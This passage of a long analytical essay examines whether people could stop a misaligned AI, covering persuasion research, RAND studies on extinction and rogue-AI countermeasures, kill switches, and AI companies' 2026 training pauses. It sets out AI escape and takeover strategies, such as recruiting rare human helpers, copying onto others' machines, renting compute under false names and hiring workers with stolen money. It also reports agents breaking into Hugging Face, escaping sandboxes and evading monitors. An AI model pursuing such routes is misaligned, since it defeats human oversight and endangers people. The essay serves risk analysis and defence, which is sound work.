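If persuasion comes mainly from the number of claims, human attention should limit it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. To move the imaginary operator from 95 to 50 by this method alone, an AI would need something like 150,000 claims, which would take her about forty days to read without sleep at the experiment's pace. The fitted line can't be relied on that far beyond the data, but the estimate illustrates how poorly adding more claims would work for an AI that needed to convince everybody.

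Persuasive skill also varied surprisingly little among people, with a typical spread of less than one point within a group of human persuaders. If the world's best debaters are hardly better than their colleagues at persuading a stranger, perhaps even greater skill would add little.

Real targets can also walk away. The participants had agreed to a long conversation and were paid for it, and the AI-box rules forbade the gatekeeper from leaving. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently, and that login and identity checks may keep an AI from reaching its targets. An AI has almost no chance to persuade a guard who is instructed to shut it down before reading its messages.

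These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything, but weaker reasons to think that the measured effects are near the limit. Each AI in the experiment had only a quarter of an hour with someone who didn't know it. An AI that had worked with an operator for two years would know what worried her, and she would have found it right about most things. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage may not extend to human persuaders whom the audience already trusts, but by then the operator might trust the AI as she would a human colleague. *Artificial Influence* (2023) adds that an AI never tires, can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, and can learn from its conversations with other people. An AI could also tell the truth selectively. For example, it could point to a real emergency, which would be a very good argument for leaving a useful system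 on.

### An AI may need only a few people

An AI that wants to escape or avoid being shut down doesn't need to persuade the average person. Yudkowsky remarks that where security is lax, a real AI could get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. Hinton's Capitol example is similar, because it took only a few thousand willing people in a country of more than 300 million.

An AI that can approach enough people is likely to find a helper even if it rarely persuades anyone. If one person in a thousand would help, an AI that approached 1,000 people at random would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper, and over 99 per cent if it approached 5,000. Even if there is a limit to persuasion that protects nearly everyone, the AI could still recruit the exceptions, who might be lonely, greedy, or already convinced that machines deserve to be free.

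Each time the AI approaches someone, it also risks exposure. Suppose each person it contacts has a chance *p* of helping it and a chance *q* of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. The chance that the AI finds a helper before anyone reports it is *p* / (*p* + *q*). If one person in a thousand would help and one in a hundred would report it, that chance is about 9 per cent. If reports are as rare as helpers, it is 50 per cent. Companies can raise *q* by giving staff an easy way to report odd requests and by taking the reports seriously. They can also limit who has anything useful to offer the AI, for example by restricting access to the servers.

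Even modest average effects are worrying for public decisions, where changing a minority of minds can change the result. If 55 per cent of voters favoured shutting down a class of AI systems, persuading one in ten of those supporters to change their minds would reduce support to 49.5 per cent, without any voter betraying anything. The opposing side could use AI too, as LeCun expects, and the effect would fade unless the conversations continued, but people already talk to chatbots every day.

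An AI may sometimes not need to persuade anyone. For example, Hugging Face's servers ran code from one of OpenAI's agents without a person approving it.

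## Studies of fighting an AI that has escaped

Even if people recognised a misaligned AI and agreed to stop it, they would still have to defeat any copies already running on machines that its makers do not control. Nobody has faced this situation, so the evidence comes from desk studies and a role-playing exercise. Most are by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the cold war.

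### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Their starting hypothesis, Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate to kill everyone.

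They asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try, and counted only complete extinction as success. A catastrophe that left a few thousand people alive would not have refuted the hypothesis, since Vermeer thinks a group that small could eventually revive the species.

The team found that nuclear war was the least likely way to kill everyone. Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The team could not determine whether an engineered disease could kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would also have to reach the survivors. The team did find that heating the planet with manufactured gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide was an extinction threat. But it was unclear to the team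 what part an AI would play, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length.

They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
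- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked even one of the four would fail. The team still could not rule out extinction, because somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen models scheme and deceive.

An AI that is merely indifferent to people could still meet the first requirement, because it could adopt human extinction as an instrumental goal if it regarded every survivor as a threat. It would have less reason to do so if the only survivors lived in a few isolated villages and could not interfere with it. Some people might therefore survive, but that would hardly be a success.

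Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers, and would still work if nobody had noticed that an AI was misaligned. He does not recommend stopping AI development, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain danger.

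### Control takes less than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats of this kind, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period, if it wanted to.

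The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could enforce the surrender. An AI would need robots, or people willing to serve it, to enforce one. But the Observatory is right that RAND studied a different question. Its study gives some reassurance that people would survive an attack, but almost no reason to think they would still be in charge afterwards.

The Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why an AI would limit itself to three methods, and that nobody can predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. One commenter answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a method that RAND had missed. The Observatory replied that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, as past regimes have done. This is a plausible way to kill people after a takeover, but it does not explain how the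 AI would take control.

### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread worldwide

Later the same year, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined ways to counter an AI that had already escaped. Vermeer assumed that the AI was spreading around the world and that the authorities knew it was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only measures that might work globally and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice, which excluded, for example, cutting the power to particular data centres and trying to deter the AI or negotiate with it.

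The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would produce sudden high voltages in wires on the ground, which can destroy attached electronics. But buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows would reduce its strength tenfold, and large data centres may have unusually good shielding. The strongest part of each pulse would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out to let the atmosphere recover.

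Those explosions might do more damage to power grids than to the computers inside the buildings. Losing the grid would hurt both the AI and the people fighting it, and the AI might recover first if it had shielded robots or backup copies. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and he considers three ways to do it. One is to make the largest networks stop announcing the routes by which data can reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all those networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

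Another option is to switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. This would be easier to organise because only twelve organisations run these servers. Nine are based in the United States, and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But most lookups would probably keep working for about a day because other computers store copies of the information. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly because people find numbers hard to remember.

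The third way is to disconnect the cables. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would remain, however. He considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available.

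Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove its copies without the internet to coordinate, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate offline.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with specialised software. Programs that Vermeer calls *digital vermin* would copy themselves onto the same machines as the AI and use up the computing power it needed. A *hunter/killer AI* would delete any copies of the rogue AI it found. Both would have to break into computers about as well as the rogue AI did, and the hunter would also have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements conflict, since restrictions that kept the hunter safe might also make it too weak to win. However, the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken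 into.

If the rogue AI's makers still had a copy of it, they could also train a hunter against that copy, much as researchers trained an attacker against KataGo. This would work less well if the escaped AI had changed itself since.

| Option | What it would have to achieve | Collateral damage | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroy shielded electronics over a huge area without provoking nuclear retaliation | Power, communications and computing, perhaps nuclear war | May not be viable, and a last resort at most |
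| Internet shutdown | Stop the AI from finding other routes between its copies | Banking, public safety, industry and much else | Very hard to carry out, and would contain the AI without removing it |
| Specialised AI | Outcompete or delete the copies while staying under control | Less than the others, unless the software itself escapes | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

Vermeer suggests combining them, perhaps by releasing the hunters first and then closing the internet to stop any surviving copies from spreading. The hunters would need the same connections as the AI, so closing the internet too early would cut them off, but waiting too long could let the AI keep moving.

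He judges that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. This judgement rests on careful argument from known facts about networks and electronics, not on a test. In places it also relies on what a "very clever" AI might be able to do, which is hard to dispute because he sets no limit on the AI's abilities. His conclusion concerns drastic measures that one country could take alone, and he says that countries that had planned together could use faster and more local responses. He also concludes that people should do all they can to prevent such an escape.

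### An attack by an unknown enemy

Vermeer's analysis begins after the authorities have identified the AI as the enemy. He and three RAND colleagues also ran an exercise, called Robot Insurgency, in which the players had to respond before they knew that an AI was the enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people, in four groups, played senior US officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

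Each two-hour run began after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power supplies had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries were reporting similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible.

They spent much of the time on that question, because what they wanted to do depended on the answer.

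| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. An AI that could hide its aims could exploit this by leaving evidence implicating a foreign government.

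Players in every group therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive or disruptive action. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could switch them off selectively. With no better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

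In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. All four groups wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to organise anything. In two groups, players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy suspect machines, since people might also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

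Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Their opinion is weak evidence about a real conflict, because RAND had written the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario, and nothing the players recommended in the first half could prevent it. The exercise is better evidence of how people behave when they cannot identify an attacker. A week may even have been generous, since OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

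### What a kill switch can stop

The targeted shutdown that RAND's players wanted became a public issue in September 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers were warning that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity. NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* reported that an Anthropic co-founder had told the BBC that kill switches might have to become compulsory. Hinton objected that an AI could persuade people not to use the switch. Whether the switch would work if used is a separate engineering question.

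Shutting down an AI would probably work if it runs only on machines its operator controls. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, also considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and practice if the system is centralised and entirely under its operator's control. Eric Schmidt's confidence in 2016 that an AI could be shut down was reasonable for such machines.

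Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so cutting the power at one site would not stop them. An operator can still send the same command to every site, but it needs an accurate list of what is running and where. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of the models it was trying to shut down.

Stopping an AI becomes much harder once it has copied itself onto other people's machines. Papernot compares such an AI to a computer worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, and says that people would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". Suppose people have a 99.9 per cent chance of removing the AI from each machine, independently of the others. They would clear all 100 machines in a group of that size about 90 per cent of the time, but all 10,000 in a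 larger group only about once in 22,000 attempts.

If people missed one copy, though, they would not necessarily have lost. The outcome over time depends on how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before people remove it. If the average is 0.8, a population of 10,000 shrinks to about one copy in 41 rounds of copying and removal. If it is 1.2, one surviving copy grows back to 10,000 in about 51 rounds. A measure that only slows the AI's spread, such as a partial internet shutdown, could therefore decide the outcome if people kept removing copies during the slowdown and the average fell below one.

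A large model could also hide on fewer computers than an ordinary worm, because it needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity. Data-centre owners could look for unexplained use of both. But an AI might rent computers legally under a false name, and its use would then look like any other customer's.

The other difficulty with the switch is that, as businesses, public services and hospitals come to rely on AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop their legitimate work. Papernot calls the costs and drawbacks "enormous". Even a centralised system that would stop instantly has this problem. An operator who had to shut down software at thousands of hospitals to stop one suspect model would want a great deal of evidence first, and collecting it would give the model more time.

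Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that talk of kill switches encourages the misleading idea that the greatest risk is AI developing a will of its own. He considers people's growing dependence on AI a more concrete risk. But the two risks are connected, because people who cannot manage without an AI will hesitate to switch it off, even when something has gone wrong with it.

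Legislation can require an off switch, but shutting down the AI may still cause too much disruption. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate systems safely, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable. A rule could also require important services to have a backup that works without the AI, such as a hospital's paper records or a second supplier. Players in all four of RAND's groups wanted backups for critical infrastructure. Backups would make it less disruptive to act on a suspicion, so operators would not have to wait until they were certain.

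### An AI's need for power, chips and repairs

Even without a working kill switch, people would have the advantage that AI depends on human industry, as Richards and colleagues emphasise. RAND's study of extinction supports their argument. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, RAND writes that AI's present infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died.

However well an AI can plan, it still needs workers to do physical repairs, such as replacing a burnt-out transformer. An AI that killed its maintenance workers would soon stop working too, so a competent one would not attack them until it had another way to do their work. Until then, people could expect it to keep most of them alive.

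Using this dependence to stop the AI is more difficult, because people would have to withhold what it needs. Withholding some supplies would take years to work. For example, if a tenth of an AI's chips failed every year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, it would still have half of them after about six and a half years. Cutting off its electricity would work much faster, but the same grid usually supplies homes and hospitals. Workers would also have to refuse together, and so would governments, because an AI with copies in many countries could move its work to any country whose government was still willing to supply it.

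The usual reply to Richards and colleagues is that robots could take over the work. Another RAND paper says that a software update may one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. The danger would be greatest if human-level AI were combined with robots that moved well, handled objects skilfully and carried their own computers. The paper also says that robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly.

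One commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* thought that drones could already do some of the physical work that RAND had assumed would require more advanced robots. Drones may be enough to hurt people, but they cannot rebuild a turbine or run a chip factory, so an AI might be able to cause a catastrophe years before it could survive one. During those years a rational AI would have a good reason to hold back, and the danger would come mainly from an AI that was reckless or mistaken about its own needs.

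An AI might not need robots if it could use human workers. The Observatory suggests it could hire them with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. This is quite plausible for small jobs, since most electricians, for example, do not check who ultimately owns the building they are working in. Hiring people would also let the AI do without the physical abilities that RAND lists as a requirement, at least for a while.

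Workers need food, transport, medicine and shops, whether an AI hires them or deceives them. Chips come from a worldwide industry of specialised suppliers, so an AI that relied on human labour to make them would have to keep a large part of the economy going. An AI could use human labour to help it take control, but it could hardly rely on that labour after killing nearly everyone.

### When a misaligned AI would spare people

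If an AI needed a working human economy, it might do better by trading with people than by robbing them. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, develops this idea in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Thompson assumes a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or punish it, for example by cutting its electricity and computing power.

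Thompson gives each outcome a symbol instead of a number. The invented numbers below have the order that his model requires.

| What happens | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 4 | 4 |
| It steals the zinc and people do nothing | 10 | −6 |
| It steals the zinc and people punish it cheaply | −20 | −3 |
| It steals the zinc and people punish it at great cost | −20 | −15 |

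The AI moves first, so it has to predict how people would respond to a theft. If they would lose 3 by punishing the AI, they will do so, because they would lose 6 by accepting the theft. The AI would then end up with −20, so it buys the zinc and gets 4. If people would lose 15 by punishing the AI, they are better off accepting the theft, so the AI steals. It buys the zinc only when people would lose less by punishing a theft than by accepting it.

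This shows why it matters how much disruption a kill switch would cause, even if nobody ever uses it. Every service that comes to depend on an AI makes switching it off more disruptive. Eventually the threat to do so stops being credible and no longer deters the AI. Backups for those services would keep the threat credible, so a country that could manage without the AI for a month might never have to.

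The threat also depends on people noticing the theft. If they are willing to punish the AI and have a chance *q* of catching it, stealing gives the AI an average of 10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*, or 10 − 30*q*. When *q* is above 20 per cent, this is less than the 4 it would get from trading. A harsh punishment can therefore deter an AI even when detection is poor, but no punishment will deter an AI that expects never to be caught.

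Thompson then makes the AI too strong for people to punish, and considers three situations in which it might still spare them:

- If several AIs compete for what people produce, people can leave the greediest one for another, so each has a reason to take less.
- If one AI rules everyone, it loses future income by ruining them. A sufficiently patient AI would take only part of what they make each year, like a rational dictator.
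- If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can still threaten to produce only what they need to live on. It cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so it has to pay for them in advance.

He borrows the last idea from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

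How much a ruling AI takes from people could depend on how patient it is. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year. The AI can take all 100 once, which ruins them, or take 30 every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's, the yearly payments are worth 30 / (1 − *d*), which is more than 100 when *d* is above 0.7. An AI that expected somebody to replace it soon would value later years less, so it would be more likely to take everything. The same expectation might lead an AI to attempt a takeover early.

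The argument usefully corrects the idea that a powerful and indifferent AI would automatically kill everyone. Its weakest point is the assumption that the AI would want something people produce. If robots using the same land and electricity would give the AI more than 30 units a year, it would gain by replacing people, however patient it was. Thompson's case for survival and Richards and colleagues' case for human advantage would both weaken as robots improved.

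Competition between AIs may also protect people less than competition between businesses does, because AIs could agree to share the proceeds instead. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face showed that copies of a model can cooperate on a large scale. Thompson also cites Joshua Gans's earlier economic argument that an AI might hold back from seizing everything because it could not control the other AIs it would need to help it, and so would have its own alignment problem.

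Thompson's economic argument is about whether an AI would spare people, not about defeating it. He acknowledges that people become worse off as their position weakens. People who handed over 30 per cent of their output to an AI they could not remove would have survived it but not countered it.

### Plans that depend on other people

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus objects that stories about AI takeovers tend to let the AI's plans work. He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word *friction* for everything that goes wrong when somebody tries to carry out a plan. Information turns out to be false, machines break down and, worst of all, other people do not do what the planner expected.

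Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin had an army and secret services, but he planned largely alone and depended on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. He badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. An AI that relied on human helpers for information could be misled in the same way, especially if they were paid by results. Elkus adds that people are good at tricking automated systems. Uber and Lyft drivers have worked together to make the companies' software raise fares, and much of the traffic that advertisers measure online is fake.

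He does not claim to have refuted the takeover scenarios. His objection is strongest against plans that need many people to cooperate for a long time, such as running a secret workforce or a global chip industry. It is weaker against an AI that only tries to copy itself to another computer, which involves few people or none. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in despite plenty of friction, including days of failed experiments. Even a plan that fails can do terrible harm, as the invasion of Ukraine did.

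The people fighting the AI would face friction too. The US government would need the cooperation of twelve organisations in four countries to switch off the root servers, and all of them would want to know why. Officials would need up-to-date information from companies to isolate the right data centres, and those companies might be slow to admit a problem. Some officials would probably mistake the crisis for a Chinese attack. Governments can remove some of these obstacles by agreeing in advance who may order a shutdown and by practising one. RAND's players said that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

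## Whether companies and governments stopped when warned in 2026

People will use a shutdown plan only if they agree that the danger justifies shutting an AI down. In 2026, AI companies and governments had to make that decision about present-day agents. They knew that something had gone wrong once the attack on Hugging Face became public in July, so their response tests whether people will oppose a dangerous AI after recognising it.

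### Promises made before the summer

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. No leading laboratory paused. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down "made little sense back then" because developers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about research, but the signatories also wanted to give governments time to prepare rules, which would still have been useful three years later.

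In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June it was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev. The blogger called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

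### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI paused for the first time because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have cyberattack abilities at the level OpenAI calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the incident the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. For two weeks, it also halted *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for good results, on its latest models meant for release.

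OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

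Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while evading its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

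OpenAI announced on 23 October that it was resuming frontier AI training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had said a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

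The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay, and dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

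| Company and month | What it stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack, and evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Its own models' break-ins | Several weeks |
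| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Shelved, with Astra 6.2 out by late November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks |

In every case the company itself decided what to stop and when to restart.

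### What the companies asked others to do

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that some critics called the signatories naive about China, while others said the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

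According to the passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. This request was more modest than the headline suggests, because a government could have agreed to all of it without slowing any company down.

Amodei went further in September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

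- outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, who would work inside each company and check its safety practices
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei also made clear that pacing did not mean halting training.

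Amodei's second essay, published with the November delay, proposes a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments.

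On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company suggested setting the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but did not explain who would enforce them. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather never build a superintelligence than build one that took control from humanity.

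### What governments did

No government ordered any of these pauses. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement in August to slow down, although the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release.

President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report in which he said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. They also quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

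The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, where players who suspected China of the attack prepared for conflict with it. But the channel does not oblige either country to slow its AI development.

Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and says calls for new restrictions are growing. States have led on AI regulation so far, and politicians are still arguing over whether federal law should override state laws.

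### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security worries, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example shows that a company can hold back a product without waiting for its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a company could keep doing so if a danger lasted for years, since it would lose more customers every month.

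Competition with China is probably the most influential reason for not stopping. Zuckerberg has called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that much of the lobbying to promote the idea comes from American technology companies. They warn, though, that China may start racing if it believes the United States is.

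Delay also postpones any benefits from AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, a long pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

Other critics question the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

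### How much the pauses prove

Two leading companies interrupted their most important work in response to the warnings, which was more than the general indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares had complained of a year earlier. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored. It later said that the September pause had carried a "real competitive cost".

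Anthropic may have lost more. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of its lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

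These figures and judgements come from the companies, and outsiders cannot check most of them. The techtrenches.dev blogger points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

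The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about a seventh of the six months that campaigners requested in 2023. Meanwhile, the companies kept selling AI and releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models in November.

Most of the pauses followed a visible incident. A misaligned AI that concealed its aims would not cause one, so the response to the agents' break-ins is weak evidence of whether companies would stop for a danger that had not yet hurt anybody. Two of the decisions are better evidence. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra partly because of what tests suggested the model could do, and Anthropic delayed its next model without any incident. But Amodei had written in September that the attack on Hugging Face was one of two things that convinced him to slow down, so Anthropic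 might not have acted in November without it.

Whether the delays were long enough depends on how much work remains. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations over an international slowdown. If he is right, the pauses of 2026 gave people a tiny fraction of the time they need. The pauses are reasonable evidence that companies will pause for days or weeks after a public scare, but not that they would stop for years.

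### Why companies need so much evidence to stop

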